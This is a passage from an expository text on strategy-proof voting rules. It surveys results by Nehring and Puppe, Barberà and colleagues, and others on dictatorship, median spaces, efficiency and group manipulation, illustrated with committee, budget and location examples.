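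For spaces that are not totally blocked, Nehring and Puppe construct rules without a dictator. In the court example, a chain leads from accepting the contract to rejecting the breach, then to rejecting liability, then to rejecting the contract. No chain leads from a rejection to an acceptance. The court can therefore make acceptance harder than rejection, and its judgments are consistent if acceptance requires unanimity. In some other spaces, the properties fall into groups that no critical family connects, and a different voter can control each group.

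### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem again

When outcomes have no structure, "is a" implies "is not b". If there are at least three outcomes, "is not b" also conditionally entails "is c", since c is the only possibility left once we exclude all the others. For three outcomes, this gives

is a → is not b → is c → is not a → is b → is not c → is a.

With more outcomes, similar chains connect all the properties, so the space is totally blocked and only dictatorships are strategy-proof and onto. With two outcomes, "is not b" means "is a", and there is no third outcome for the chain to pass through.

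The earlier quota inequalities exclude every anonymous rule for three unstructured outcomes. Total blockedness also excludes every unequal division of power except dictatorship.

### Rings, committees and budgets

Nehring and Puppe show that a cycle is totally blocked unless it has exactly four outcomes. Suppose eight sites lie on a ring road. The half-circles 1–4, 4–7 and 7–2 form a critical family, because any two of them overlap but no site is in all three. If an outcome in 7–2 is also in 1–4, it can't be in 4–7, so it must be in 8–3, the other half of the ring. In this way, each half-circle conditionally entails the one that starts a step earlier, and eight such steps go all the way round. With four sites, each half-circle contains only two sites, and any three half-circles include two that don't overlap, so the argument fails. It should fail, because a ring of four outcomes is the same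 as two independent yes-or-no projects.

The result assumes that betweenness follows shortest paths around the ring, so it doesn't apply to the committee with two related applicants, whose five outcomes form a ring with a different betweenness.

For committees, a small change in the permitted size can make a large difference. Suppose there are ten applicants.

| Permitted size | Feasible committees | Strategy-proof onto rules |
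|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,024 | A separate vote on each applicant, with any winning coalitions |
| At least one | 1,023 | Many, including anonymous rules whose hiring quotas add up to at most 1 |
| One to nine | 1,022 | Only dictatorships |
| Exactly one | 10 | Only dictatorships |

Suppose a committee must appoint at least k and at most k′ of K applicants, with K ≥ 3 and 0 < k ≤ k′ < K. Any K − k + 1 rejections form a critical family, and so do any k′ + 1 appointments. Each family has at least two members, so rejecting one applicant conditionally entails appointing any other, and appointing one conditionally entails rejecting any other. These links create the same chain as on the 6-cycle. With only one of the two limits, the links run in only one direction.

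Whether a budget problem admits only dictators depends on how voters value unspent money. Suppose a council divides eight units of money among books, evening opening and a reserve. Each voter values a division by adding up the values of its three amounts, and each further unit allocated to the same purpose is worth no more than the one before.

If a voter values every unit in the reserve equally, their preferences are quasi-linear, so whether they want a third unit for books does not depend on spending on evening opening. Nehring and Puppe treat such preferences over the two kinds of spending as single-peaked on a grid with infeasible points. Under the usual assumption that voters' ideals are feasible, anonymous rules are possible for any number of kinds of spending. If voters value each unit of books and evening opening more than a unit of the reserve, their preferences over the affordable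 plans may not be single-peaked, as with the council that cannot afford both a library and a pool.

Without quasi-linearity, the reserve matters more as it shrinks. A voter may want a third unit for books when the reserve holds six units, but not when evening opening has reduced it to one. The appropriate betweenness then treats the reserve as another coordinate, so y is between x and z only if all three amounts are. Nehring and Puppe show that this space is totally blocked, so even voters with additive preferences and diminishing returns are left with only dictatorships. (With books and the reserve alone, the outcomes would form a line.)

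### Local dictators and how they spread

A rule can avoid dictatorship and still give one voter too much power. A local dictator is a voter who wins alone both for some property and for its negation, and so decides that issue whatever the others want.

Local dictators arise when part of a space is totally blocked. If every voter's peak is among the outcomes that share some list of properties, such as all the committees that reject a particular applicant, then so is the result, because the shared properties have unanimous support. The rule is therefore strategy-proof and onto on this smaller space, so if the smaller space is totally blocked, some voter dictates there.

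For example, suppose a panel must hire at least one of four candidates but at most two of the first three. When the panel rejects the fourth, it must hire one or two of the others, which is the 6-cycle problem. Some voter, say Ann, therefore decides on each of the first three. Ann can also secure the fourth, because otherwise the panel would hire no one when she wanted only the fourth and every other voter rejected the fourth. But the rule may let any other voter secure the fourth too, so Ann need not be a complete dictator.

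Nehring and Puppe give a political example with a Socialist, a Green, a Democrat and a Republican. Socialists and Greens both prefer the Democrat to the Republican, but either may prefer the Democrat to the other left-wing candidate. The Socialist, the Green and the Democrat are therefore all neighbours, and some voter dictates the choice among them. The group could still elect the Republican if everyone ranks the Republican first, and otherwise elect this voter's favourite among the other three.

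If we add a Libertarian and a religious fundamentalist to the right of the Republican, with neither clearly further right than the other, the Republican and these two also form a triangle of neighbours and have a local dictator. One local dictator can make the Green win, and the other can make the fundamentalist win. Since only one candidate can win, the two dictators must be the same voter, who then controls the whole election.

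Local dictatorship can also spread one outcome at a time. If part of a space is totally blocked and an outcome outside it has two neighbours inside it, then the smallest set that is defined by shared properties and contains both the blocked part and that outcome is totally blocked too. In the budget without quasi-linearity, the last unit can go to books, evening opening or the reserve, and the three resulting plans are neighbours of each other. Another plan has two neighbours in this triangle, a further plan has two in the enlarged set, and so on until one voter controls the whole budget.

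This adapts an idea from *Dictatorial domains* (Aswal, Chatterji and Sen, 2003), which starts from the preferences and doesn't assume a property space. Two outcomes are connected if some preference in the domain ranks one first and the other second, and another preference does the reverse. A domain is linked if we can list the outcomes so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. On any linked domain with at least three outcomes, every strategy-proof onto rule is dictatorial.

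A linked domain can be small. With M outcomes, it needs only 2M − 3 connections, and Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999, working-paper version) note that 4M − 6 rankings can provide them. For ten outcomes, that is 34 rankings, compared with the 90 needed for a rich domain. In each ranking, the outcomes below second place can be in any order.

Neither approach generalizes the other. The linked-domain theorem applies to preferences that fit no property space, but it requires three outcomes that are all connected to each other, and the 6-cycle has no such triple. Choosing a committee of one to nine members from ten applicants is a more extreme case, because no smaller part of its space is totally blocked and so there is no local dictatorship to start from. Pramanik (2015) extended the linked-domain theorem by weakening the definition of a connection and by showing that fewer connections are enough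 if each is stronger.

Aswal and colleagues also found that a domain allows a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule if everyone who ranks a certain outcome first has the same second choice. The proof uses a rule like the earlier one for a committee where every member with peak 5 ranked 4 second. With three outcomes, removing any of the six rankings creates such a fixed second choice, so dictatorship is unavoidable only when all six are allowed.

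Their application to committees is a case of the earlier result that most constraints leave only dictatorships when voters may have any separable preference and their ideals need not be feasible. Under these conditions, requiring a committee to have at least one member excludes the anonymous rules in the table. Voters who would ideally appoint nobody can rank the one-member committees in any order above all other feasible committees, and these rankings make the domain linked.

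### Dictators on road networks

Schummer and Vohra (2002), in *Strategy-Proof Location on a Network*, study how to choose a site anywhere along a network of roads when voters care only about their distance from it. On a tree, the strategy-proof onto rules use a median-like rule on each path, and the rules on overlapping paths must be consistent. On a single loop, the only such rules are dictatorships.

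The proof divides the loop into short overlapping stretches, on each of which the rule must be median-like. When some voters report one end of a stretch and the rest report the other, the outcome is one of those two ends. If a group gets its way by reporting the clockwise end of one stretch, it also does so on every other stretch. The outcome is therefore always some voter's peak, and moving the peaks around the loop shows that it must always be the same voter's.

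A network with several loops has one dictator for all the loops and the roads between them. Other voters can have some influence on the branches that lead away from them. For example, if one road leads off a ring, the outcome can be the point on the ring nearest to voter 1's peak whenever any voter's peak is on the ring, and otherwise the peak nearest to the ring. In general, the outcome must lie on the route from the dictator's peak to the part of the network that contains the loops. Schummer and Vohra compare this to a city where one voter picks either an exact site in the centre or a suburb, in which case all the other voters choose the site within that suburb.

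These results are compatible with the earlier example of a town square with dead-end streets, which allows majority voting, because the only possible sites there are the four corners and the ends of the streets. If any point along the streets is possible, the square becomes a continuous loop and has a dictator. Nehring and Puppe consider their results consistent with Schummer and Vohra's because a continuous loop contains infinitely many outcomes and so cannot be a 4-cycle, though the preferences also differ.

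### Median points and a status quo

An outcome is a median point if it has a median with any two other outcomes. Every outcome in a median space is a median point, but other spaces may also contain some. A quasi-median space has at least one.

Critical families make median points easy to find, because an outcome is a median point exactly when it has at most one property from each critical family. If a median point x had two properties, G₁ and G₂, from the same family, we could take one outcome that lacks only G₁ from that family and another that lacks only G₂. Their median with x would then have every property in the family, which is impossible because no outcome has them all. The same argument shows why critical families in a median space are pairs.

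| Feasible outcomes | Median points | Anonymous rules |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of three projects | All eight outcomes | Any quota for each project |
| At least one of three candidates | 111, 110, 101 and 011 | Hiring quotas that add up to at most 1 |
| The same, but not both of the first two, who are related | 101 and 011 | One vote hires the third candidate, and the relatives' hiring quotas add up to 1 |
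| The court's consistent positions | 000 | Unanimity to accept any proposition |
| One or two of three applicants | None | None |

Each median point can serve as the status quo of a unanimity rule, which keeps every property of the status quo unless all voters oppose it. A single voter whose peak is the status quo can therefore secure it. The rule always gives an outcome because each critical family contains at most one property that a single voter can secure. The other properties in the family need everyone's support, so a voter who secures that one property also belongs to the winning coalitions for the others.

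Conversely, the status quo of a unanimity rule must be a median point. If two voters have peaks y and z, the outcome has every property that y and z share and every property that either shares with the status quo. The outcome is therefore the median of y, z and the status quo, which acts as a phantom voter. With two voters, every anonymous strategy-proof onto rule has this form.

Nehring and Puppe prove that anonymous strategy-proof onto rules exist for every number of voters if and only if the space is quasi-median. If chains lead from some property to its negation and back, the two have the same winning coalitions. An anonymous rule must then settle that issue by majority, and the vote can tie when the number of voters is even. If no property has such chains, one can choose one side of each issue so that no critical family contains two of the chosen properties. These properties are compatible,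 and the outcome that has them all is a median point.

Unanimity rules are rarely attractive, but many quasi-median spaces also allow other rules. Suppose a panel of seven considers two women and two men and must hire at least as many women as men. Hiring both women and neither man is a median point. Under the unanimity rule with this as the status quo, a woman needs only one vote, while a man needs all seven. A less extreme rule requires three votes for a woman and five for a man. The panel cannot require four votes for each, because the hiring constraint means the voting rule must favor women.

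For quasi-linear budgets, every plan that spends on at most one purpose is a median point. If the status quo spends everything on books, the unanimity rule gives books the largest amount any voter wants and gives every other purpose the smallest amount any voter wants. The result is always affordable because it spends no more on any purpose than the plan preferred by the voter who wants the most for books.

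Unanimity rules treat the issues alike in that every property of the status quo has the same winning coalitions. Without a dictator, this weaker form of neutrality is possible only on quasi-median spaces, and full neutrality only on median spaces.

### Anonymous rules that need an odd number of voters

A few spaces without median points still have anonymous rules, but only for odd numbers of voters. Nehring and Puppe's simplest example has five yes-or-no issues and 16 feasible outcomes. Issues 4 and 5 cannot both be "yes". If both are "no", all eight combinations of the first three issues are feasible. If exactly one is "yes", only four of these combinations are feasible, and they form a median space.

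The group decides the first three issues by majority and needs unanimity for a "yes" on issue 4 or 5. If all voters want "yes" on issue 4, all their peaks lie in the same median space, so majority voting on the first three issues gives a feasible result. The same holds for issue 5. In every other case, issues 4 and 5 are both "no" and any result on the first three issues is feasible. This is the only anonymous rule for the space, and it fails for an even number of voters because the majority votes can tie.

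Nehring and Puppe consider such spaces contrived and unlikely to matter in applications. In these spaces, a group with an even number of voters can still come close to treating them equally by giving one voter two votes.

If we allow rules that work only for odd numbers of voters, an anonymous rule exists exactly when some rule has no local dictator, that is, no voter who alone decides an issue. The condition on the space is that no critical family contains three properties linked by chains in both directions to one another and to their negations. Three such properties would have the same winning coalitions as their negations, and the argument that made Ann a dictator on the 6-cycle would give one voter control of all three.

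## When is a strategy-proof rule also efficient and safe from coalitions?

Strategy-proofness prevents any single voter from gaining by lying, but it does not guarantee that the outcome is efficient or that a group cannot gain by lying together. On a line, every strategy-proof onto rule is efficient. But majority voting on each of three yes-or-no projects can produce an outcome that every voter likes less than the one with all three decisions reversed.

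Suppose three councillors vote on a library, a pool and a park, and each project needs two votes. Each councillor wants only one project, so their peaks are 100, 010 and 001. Every project gets one vote, and the council builds nothing. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, give additive preferences for which this is a bad result:

| | Library | Pool | Park | All three |
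|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Councillor 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Councillor 3 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 1 |

Building nothing is worth 0 to each councillor, so all of them would rather build everything. Single-peakedness allows this preference because 000 does not lie between 111 and any of the three peaks.

### How often majority voting is inefficient

Nehring and Puppe, in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, report that majority voting by three voters on three projects has only a 1/18,432 probability of being inefficient if all profiles of single-peaked rankings are equally likely. This is the product of two probabilities. First, the three peaks must be different neighbours of the same outcome, as 100, 010 and 001 are neighbours of 000. This holds for 48 of the 512 combinations of peaks, or 3/32. Second, all three voters must prefer the opposite of the majority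 outcome, which in this example means preferring 111 to 000. Only four of the 48 possible rankings with peak 100 put 111 above 000, so the probability that all three voters have such a ranking is (1/12)³, or 1/1,728.

The calculation assumes that voters' preferences are independent and that every ranking is equally likely. Few rankings make one project more important than the other two combined. If we count only additive rankings, the share that do rises from 4 in 48 to 2 in 12, and the probability of an inefficient outcome becomes 1/2,304. Inefficient outcomes could be common on a council where each member represents a district and cares mainly about that district's project.

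Nehring and Puppe add that inefficiency becomes less likely as the number of voters grows, but they warn against dismissing it in large elections. An outcome that is some voter's peak is always efficient, but even in a large electorate the winning combination may be no voter's peak. In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided on 28 propositions, which allow more than 268 million combinations, and none of the roughly 1.8 million voters had voted for the combination that won.

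### The dimension of a property space

Two issues are independent if all four combinations of their answers are possible. The dimension of a property space is the size of its largest set of pairwise independent issues.

On a line, "at least 5" and "at least 7" are not independent, because no budget is at least 7 but below 5. No other pair of issues is independent either, so a line has dimension one. A tree also has dimension one. Each road divides the sites into two groups, but any two roads produce only three of the four possible combinations. A cube has one dimension for each project, and a grid has one for each coordinate.

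A median space is one where every three outcomes have a median. Nehring and Puppe show that trees are the only one-dimensional median spaces. More generally, a median space has dimension k or less exactly when it fits inside a product of k trees without changing which outcomes lie between which. Dimension can be less intuitive in spaces that are not median. A set of outcomes with no structure has dimension one, since no outcome can be two different outcomes at once. The court's positions on contract, breach and liability have dimension two, because only contract and breach are independent.

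### Weak neutrality

A voting-by-issues rule is weakly neutral if independent properties always have the same winning coalitions. On a line or tree, every such rule is weakly neutral. On a cube or grid with at least two coordinates, weak neutrality requires every property to have the same winning coalitions, so an anonymous rule must use majority voting on every issue.

Other spaces fall in between. Suppose the outcomes are the four corners of a square and a site at the end of a street leading off one corner. The vote on whether to choose that site is not independent of the other votes, because the site is on the same side of the square as its corner. A weakly neutral rule must treat the properties of the square alike, but it can require unanimity to choose the site.

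An efficient rule must be weakly neutral. To see why, suppose there are three voters, and the library needs one vote to pass and the pool needs two. One voter has peak 11, and the other two have peak 00. The library passes and the pool fails, so the outcome is 10. If the first voter cares more about the pool and the other two object more to the library, all three prefer 01 to 10.

The general proof has the same form. If a coalition wins for one property but not for an independent one, we can give its members a peak with both properties and everyone else a peak with neither. The outcome then has the first property but not the second. On a rich domain, all voters may prefer an outcome with the second property but not the first.

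### The efficiency theorem

An almost-dictator is a voter who alone can secure at least one side of every issue and both sides of at least one issue. In the earlier election with a Socialist, a Green, a Democrat and a Republican, the voter who chose among the first three was an almost-dictator. Acting alone, that voter could elect any of those three, and could prevent a Republican victory but not bring one about.

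Nehring and Puppe prove that a strategy-proof rule on a rich single-peaked domain is efficient if and only if it is weakly neutral voting by issues and at least one of the following holds:

- the rule has an almost-dictator;
- the space is a median space of dimension one or two.

The table shows what this means for strategy-proof onto rules.

| Dimension | Median spaces | Other spaces |
|---|---|---|
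| One | Every rule is efficient | Every rule has an almost-dictator and is efficient |
| Two | A rule is efficient exactly when it is weakly neutral | Every rule lets some voter veto a property, and an efficient rule needs an almost-dictator |
| Three or more | An efficient rule needs an almost-dictator | An efficient rule needs an almost-dictator, though some spaces have anonymous rules without vetoes |

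The court has dimension two but is not a median space. If some judges accept only the first proposition (100) and the rest accept only the second (010), the court's unanimity rule rejects all three. This is inefficient, because every judge may prefer accepting all three. The panel that must hire at least one of three candidates can give its members equal votes without vetoes, but its rules are also inefficient.

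### Why two dimensions work and three do not

Suppose the library's three trustees have peaks (2, 6), (5, 9) and (9, 3) for the book budget and evening hours. Taking the median of each gives the outcome (5, 6). The horizontal and vertical lines through this point divide the grid into four quadrants, and each quadrant, counting its edges, contains a peak. For example, two of the three trustees want a budget of at most 5 and two want at least 6 evening hours, so at least one trustee must want both.

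This makes the outcome, (5, 6), efficient, because whichever way we move from it, a trustee with a peak in the opposite quadrant prefers (5, 6). For example, the alternative (7, 4) has a larger budget and shorter hours. The trustee with peak (2, 6) is in the opposite quadrant, so (5, 6) lies between that peak and (7, 4), and the trustee prefers (5, 6). The same argument works for every neutral rule on the grid, because any two of its winning coalitions share a voter.

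The trustees' original rule was not neutral, because it took the median budget but protected a status quo of 4 evening hours. For the same peaks, it gave (5, 4). No trustee's peak has both a budget of 5 or less and 4 hours or fewer, so all three may prefer (6, 5).

In three dimensions, eight regions surround the outcome. A voter whose peak lies in the region opposite an alternative would have to belong to three winning coalitions at once, and three majorities need not have a common member. In the opening example, a majority opposes each project but no voter opposes every project, so there may be no one who objects to building all three together.

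The same problem can arise under any neutral rule without a dictator, even with more than three voters. Suppose Ann belongs to a winning coalition that would lose if any member left. We can divide the voters into Ann, the rest of her coalition and everyone outside it. Any two of these groups win together, so they reproduce the opening example if their peaks are 100, 010 and 001. This can happen in every median space of dimension three or more, because each contains a three-dimensional cube.

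### Two trees and a city by the water

On a product of two trees, each with at least two outcomes, majority voting on every issue is the only anonymous rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient, and it requires an odd number of voters. On a single line, the designer has far more choice and can place n − 1 phantoms anywhere without losing efficiency. Once the trustees add a second coordinate, they can no longer protect a status quo or use evenly spaced phantoms without risking inefficiency.

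Nehring and Puppe apply the theorem to a city with a rectangular street grid and an obstacle such as a lake. Suppose a bay cuts into the city from the south, so people on opposite shores must travel around its northern end. The north–south coordinate then works like a tree that splits into two branches, one for each shore. The city fits inside the product of this tree and an east–west line. Majority voting on every issue is therefore efficient, and it selects the only site that beats each of its neighbours in a pairwise vote.

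A lake with streets all around it, however, leaves a hole in the grid. For example, removing the central intersection from a three-by-three grid leaves a ring of eight intersections, which allows only dictatorships. In general, if a connected part of the grid has a hole, every efficient strategy-proof rule has an almost-dictator.

The theorem also led Nehring and Puppe to correct Border and Jordan's claim that no strategy-proof rule without a dictator is efficient for separable quadratic preferences in two or more dimensions. The claim is true in three or more dimensions. In two, an odd number of voters can take the median of each coordinate, which is efficient by the argument about quadrants. Border and Jordan's proof is correct for two voters but does not extend to more. A neutral rule must be dictatorial with two voters, but it can use majority voting with three.

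### Weaker guarantees of efficiency

Even when a strategy-proof onto rule is inefficient, its outcome always lies in the convex hull of the voters' peaks, which is the set of outcomes that have every property all the peaks share. This is because unanimous support for a property is always enough to guarantee that the outcome has it.

Someone who knows only the voters' peaks therefore cannot find an outcome that all the voters are certain to like at least as much as the chosen outcome x and some prefer. Suppose y were such an outcome. It would have to lie between x and every peak. Some property holds for x but not for y, and if a voter's peak had that property, y would not lie between x and that peak. All the voters must therefore oppose the property, which is impossible because x has it. Nehring and Puppe interpret this as protection against renegotiation, since nobody can identify a better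 agreement from the votes alone. In the opening example, the three peaks share no property, so the hull is the whole cube and excludes nothing.

Another approach is to ask how far from the outcome an improvement must be. Nehring and Puppe call a rule k-efficient if no outcome within distance k is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. They measure the distance between two outcomes by the largest number of pairwise independent issues on which they differ. On a grid, this is the number of coordinates on which they differ. For strategy-proof rules on a median space, they show that

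- a rule is 1-efficient exactly when it is onto;
- it is 2-efficient exactly when it is weakly neutral voting by issues;
- it is 3-efficient only if it is fully efficient.

Majority voting on any number of projects is therefore 2-efficient. Starting from 000, the three councillors cannot all gain by adding one or two projects, because at least one councillor wants none of the additions. They can all gain only by adding all three at once. If the projects have different quotas, swapping one project for another may be enough to benefit everyone, as it was for the library and pool.

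### When groups can manipulate

A rule is group strategy-proof if no group of voters can misreport together and all get an outcome they prefer. When preferences are strict, an inefficient onto rule is never group strategy-proof, because if everyone prefers y to the outcome, they can all report y as their peak and the rule must choose it. For example, the three councillors can get all three projects by all voting for every project.

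But efficiency alone does not prevent joint manipulation. Suppose three voters decide on the library and pool by majority, and their peaks are 10, 11 and 00. The outcome is 10, which is efficient because it is the first voter's favourite. If the second voter cares more about the pool and the third objects more to the library, both prefer 01. They can get it if both vote for the pool and against the library.

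No other rule solves this problem while treating the voters equally and the two projects alike. Savaglio and Vannucci prove that if such a rule can produce all four combinations, it is not group strategy-proof. They also show that individual and group strategy-proofness coincide for every rule on a bounded distributive lattice and on all its sublattices exactly when the lattice is a line.

On a tree, the two requirements coincide. Suppose a group changes its votes and moves the outcome from u to v. Consider the first road on the route from u to v. The result of the vote between the two sides of this road has changed, so at least one member of the group must have switched from u's side to v's. That member's true peak is on u's side, and any route from there to v passes through u, so the member prefers u to v and does not gain. This argument fails on a grid, because a voter who wants a budget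 of 5 or less may prefer an outcome with a budget of 6 if it has better hours.

In *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules*, Vannucci (2019) generalizes this argument to every space with interval anti-exchange, a geometric property that trees have. These results use the unimodal version of single-peakedness.

### A condition on preferences

*Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, a 2010 paper by Barberà, Dolors Berga and Bernardo Moreno, gives a condition called sequential inclusion that does not require a tree or any other structure on the outcomes. Among the voters who prefer an outcome y to an outcome z, Ann can go before Bob if Bob ranks below y everything that Ann ranks no higher than z. A profile satisfies sequential inclusion if, for every y and z, at least one of any two such voters can go before the other, and these comparisons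 do not form a cycle. If every profile in a domain satisfies it, every strategy-proof rule on that domain is group strategy-proof.

An example with two voters shows why the order matters. Honest reports lead to z, but Ann and Bob both prefer y and can get it by lying together. Suppose Ann lies first. By strategy-proofness, she likes the new outcome no more than z. Because the order lets her go before Bob, he ranks that outcome below y. He can then get y by lying too, so he gains from his own lie, which strategy-proofness rules out.

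The condition holds on a line. If y is higher than z, let Ann be the voter whose range of outcomes better than z extends higher. Everything she ranks no higher than z is either at or below z on the line, or so high that Bob also ranks it no higher than z. In both cases, Bob ranks it below y. The condition fails for the two voters who wanted 01 instead of 10. One's favourite is 11 and the other's is 00, and each ranks the other's favourite last.

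Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2009), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, an earlier version of the paper, also mention single-dipped preferences, where each voter has a worst outcome and likes others more the further they are from it. Residents could have such preferences about where along a road to put a waste plant. In *Arrow on domain conditions*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) describe a weaker version of the condition as sufficient and "almost necessary". This version need only hold after suitable changes to the preferences. The two kinds of strategy-proofness can also coincide for an unhelpful reason. When preferences are unrestricted, for example, only dictatorships remain, and no group can manipulate them.

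### Which agreements would voters keep?

A joint lie is only a threat if the voters stick to it. When all three councillors in the opening example vote for every project, none of them can change the result alone, because each project has three votes and needs only two. Their agreement is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Two councillors can still gain by breaking the agreement together. If councillors 1 and 2 vote honestly while councillor 3 votes for everything, the library and pool pass but the park fails. Councillors 1 and 2 then get 3 each, compared with 1 under the agreement. Any other pair would also gain by voting honestly.

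Peleg and Sudhölter prove that every joint manipulation of a generalized median voter scheme has a weakness of this kind. They show that under every such scheme on a grid, honest voting is coalition-proof for all multidimensional single-peaked preferences. Coalition-proofness is defined recursively. One voter's report is coalition-proof if no other report gives that voter a better outcome. For a larger group, an agreement is self-enforcing if the reports of every smaller subgroup are coalition-proof when everyone else's stay fixed. The agreement is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing agreement is better for every member.

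The proof is by induction on the number of voters. Suppose all the voters could gain from a self-enforcing agreement to lie, and that the agreement raises the outcome on some coordinate. Some voters must have reported higher values on that coordinate than they want. If they return to honest reports one at a time, the outcome on that coordinate eventually falls, and everyone who has returned so far prefers the change. Some group would therefore gain by being honest about one coordinate. Peleg and Sudhölter take the smallest such group and show that its members also gain by being honest about every coordinate. This group cannot include every voter, because complete honesty would restore the original outcome, which they all like less than the agreed one. By the induction assumption, honest reports are coalition-proof within the smaller group. The group therefore has a credible reason to leave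 the agreement, so the agreement was not self-enforcing, a contradiction.

This protection assumes that subgroups can organize a second deviation. If voters can only abandon an agreement one at a time, many joint lies survive. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, call a joint lie credible if no member would gain by changing their own report while the others keep to the plan. They find that, among rules that use the same quota for every project, only those that require one vote or unanimity are immune to credible joint lies when there are more than three voters and at least two projects. With three voters, majority voting is also immune for two projects, but not for three or more.

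For example, suppose five voters decide on the library and pool by majority. One has peak 10, two have peak 11 and care more about the pool, and two have peak 00 and object more to the library. Honest voting gives 10. The last four all prefer 01 to 10, and if they all vote for 01, the pool gets four votes and the library only one. With those votes, none of the four can change either result alone.

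Barberà and colleagues point out that such agreements are not always undesirable. When all three councillors vote for everything, they trade support for each other's projects and correct an inefficient outcome. In the five-voter example, though, honest voting already produced an efficient outcome, and four voters gain at the expense of the one who wanted only the library.

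## Must preferences be single-peaked for a good strategy-proof rule to exist?

The theorems above assume that preferences are single-peaked and then find the strategy-proof rules. To work in the other direction, we can fix a rule and look for every preference that gives a voter no reason to lie under it. We can also list the properties of a good rule, such as anonymity, and ask what preferences must be like for any such rule to exist. Both approaches tend to lead to weaker forms of single-peakedness, which may restrict a preference on only one side of its peak.

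### How far can one rule's domain grow?

With a status quo of 4, the earlier committee of three changes the budget only if all the peaks are on the same side of 4, and then it chooses the peak nearest to 4.

If a member with peak 7 votes honestly, the others can produce any budget from 4 to 7. To have no reason to lie, the member must like these budgets less the further they are from 7. They must also rank 4 above every lower budget. If the others both vote for 0, for instance, an honest vote gives 4, but a vote for 0 gives 0. How the member ranks budgets above 7 doesn't matter, because whenever a lie could push the budget above 7, an honest vote already gives 7. We can therefore add a preference with peak 7 and second choice 10 to the domain, but not one that ranks 0 above 4.

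Barberà and colleagues found the corresponding condition for every generalized median voter scheme on a grid, including schemes for grids with infeasible points. They assume only that each feasible outcome is the peak of at least one permitted preference for each voter. If a voter with peak x has some influence at every level of every coordinate, the voter must rank y above z whenever

- y lies between x and z, and
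- the others can still bring about y after this voter votes for x.

Ordinary single-peakedness imposes only the first condition. Under the plain median of three peaks, any two members can bring about any outcome by agreeing on it, so the second condition always holds and the single-peaked domain is the largest. Serizawa proposed a weaker condition in 1995, which Barberà and colleagues show is necessary but not sufficient. In the status quo example, Serizawa's condition would allow the member with peak 7 to rank 0 above 4.

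Preferences can be even less single-peaked where voters have no influence. Suppose Ann alone sets a library's book budget and Bob alone sets its evening hours. Ann can't change the hours, so she has no reason to lie as long as her favourite budget is the same whatever the hours are. She may rank the other budgets in any order.

Berga (2002), in *Single-peakedness and strategy-proofness of generalized median voter schemes*, identified a maximal domain for a given scheme when outcomes vary continuously in several dimensions. This domain is again defined by a variation of single-peakedness. The discrete result is stronger, but neither implies the other.

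### Adding preferences that are not separable

Suppose a council is deciding whether to build a bridge and a road, and each project needs only one vote to pass. The first digit stands for the bridge and the second for the road.

| Voter's peak | Outcomes the others can still bring about | Condition on the rest of the ranking | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | None | 6 |
| 10 | 10, 11 | 11 above 01 | 3 |
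| 01 | 01, 11 | 11 above 10 | 3 |
| 00 | All four | 11 last | 2 |

The rule is strategy-proof for these 14 rankings, only eight of which are separable. One of the others is 11, 00, 10, 01, held by a voter who considers each project useless without the other. This voter could manipulate majority voting, but under this rule, voting for both projects guarantees both. The rule would no longer be strategy-proof if we added the ranking 00, 11, 10, 01. If another voter wants only the bridge, a voter with this ranking gets 10 by voting honestly and 11 by voting for the road.

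The domain can grow this much because every voter can veto the rejection of a project. Hatsumi, Berga and Serizawa (2014), in *A maximal domain for strategy-proof and no-vetoer rules*, considered whether any suitable rule exists instead of fixing one in advance. They proved that separable preferences form a maximal domain for strategy-proof rules without vetoers, meaning that no such rule exists if voters may have every separable preference and any others as well. This does not make separability necessary, since a domain that leaves out some separable preferences might also allow such a rule.

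### What a well-behaved rule implies

A rule is well-behaved if it is strategy-proof, anonymous and peaks-only, and chooses an outcome whenever all voters rank it first. In *On Domains that Admit Well-Behaved Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* (working paper 2010, published 2013), Chatterji, Sanver and Sen asked which domains have such a rule, without assuming that the outcomes form a line or a tree.

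We have to assume that the domain contains sufficiently varied preferences, because a domain with very few may have a well-behaved rule for uninteresting reasons. Two outcomes are linked if the domain contains two preferences that rank them first and second in opposite orders and rank all other outcomes the same way. Chatterji and colleagues assume strong path-connectedness, which means that a chain of links connects any two outcomes.

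If such a domain has a well-behaved rule for an even number of voters, they prove that it must be semi-single-peaked. This means that we can arrange the outcomes in a tree and choose one of them as a threshold so that every preference meets two conditions:

- Outcomes get worse along the route from the peak to the threshold.
- Any outcome off this route is worse than the point where its own path joins the route.

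Chatterji and colleagues illustrate this with a taxpayer whose peak is a tax rate of 10% and whose threshold is 25%. The taxpayer likes rates less as they rise from 10% to 25% and considers every higher rate worse than 25%, but may rank those higher rates in any order. On a line, the committee with a status quo of 4 allowed these same preferences, with the status quo as the threshold.

Conversely, every semi-single-peaked domain has a well-behaved rule for any number of voters. The rule chooses the outcome nearest the threshold among the peaks and the outcomes between them. That outcome is the threshold itself if the threshold lies between two of the peaks.

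The proof divides the voters into two equal blocs and treats each bloc as one voter, which is why it requires an even number of voters. It then shows that the links cannot form a loop. Suppose A, B and C were all linked to each other. When two voters have peaks A and B, the outcome must be A or B, because each voter could rank the other's peak second and get it by reporting it as their own peak. Suppose the outcome is A.

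- If the second voter swaps B and C at the top of their ranking, the outcome stays A, because A still has the same outcomes above and below it. So A wins against C.
- Now go back to peaks A and B, and let the first voter swap A and C, their top two. The outcome must be A or C, since this voter could still get A by reporting the old ranking. It must also be B or C, because those are now the two peaks. So C wins against B. By the same argument as in the first step, C also wins against A.

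A and C cannot each beat the other under an anonymous rule. The same argument rules out longer loops, so the links form a tree. When preferences are unrestricted, every pair of outcomes is linked, so no well-behaved rule exists for an even number of voters.

### How much the conclusion depends on richness

The links require a domain where voters can swap their top two outcomes without changing the rest of their ranking. Separable preferences never allow this. If a voter with the ranking 11, 01, 10, 00 swaps the first two outcomes, they now oppose the bridge, so they must also rank 00 above 10. The theorem therefore does not apply to sets of projects, even though voting by committees is strategy-proof there.

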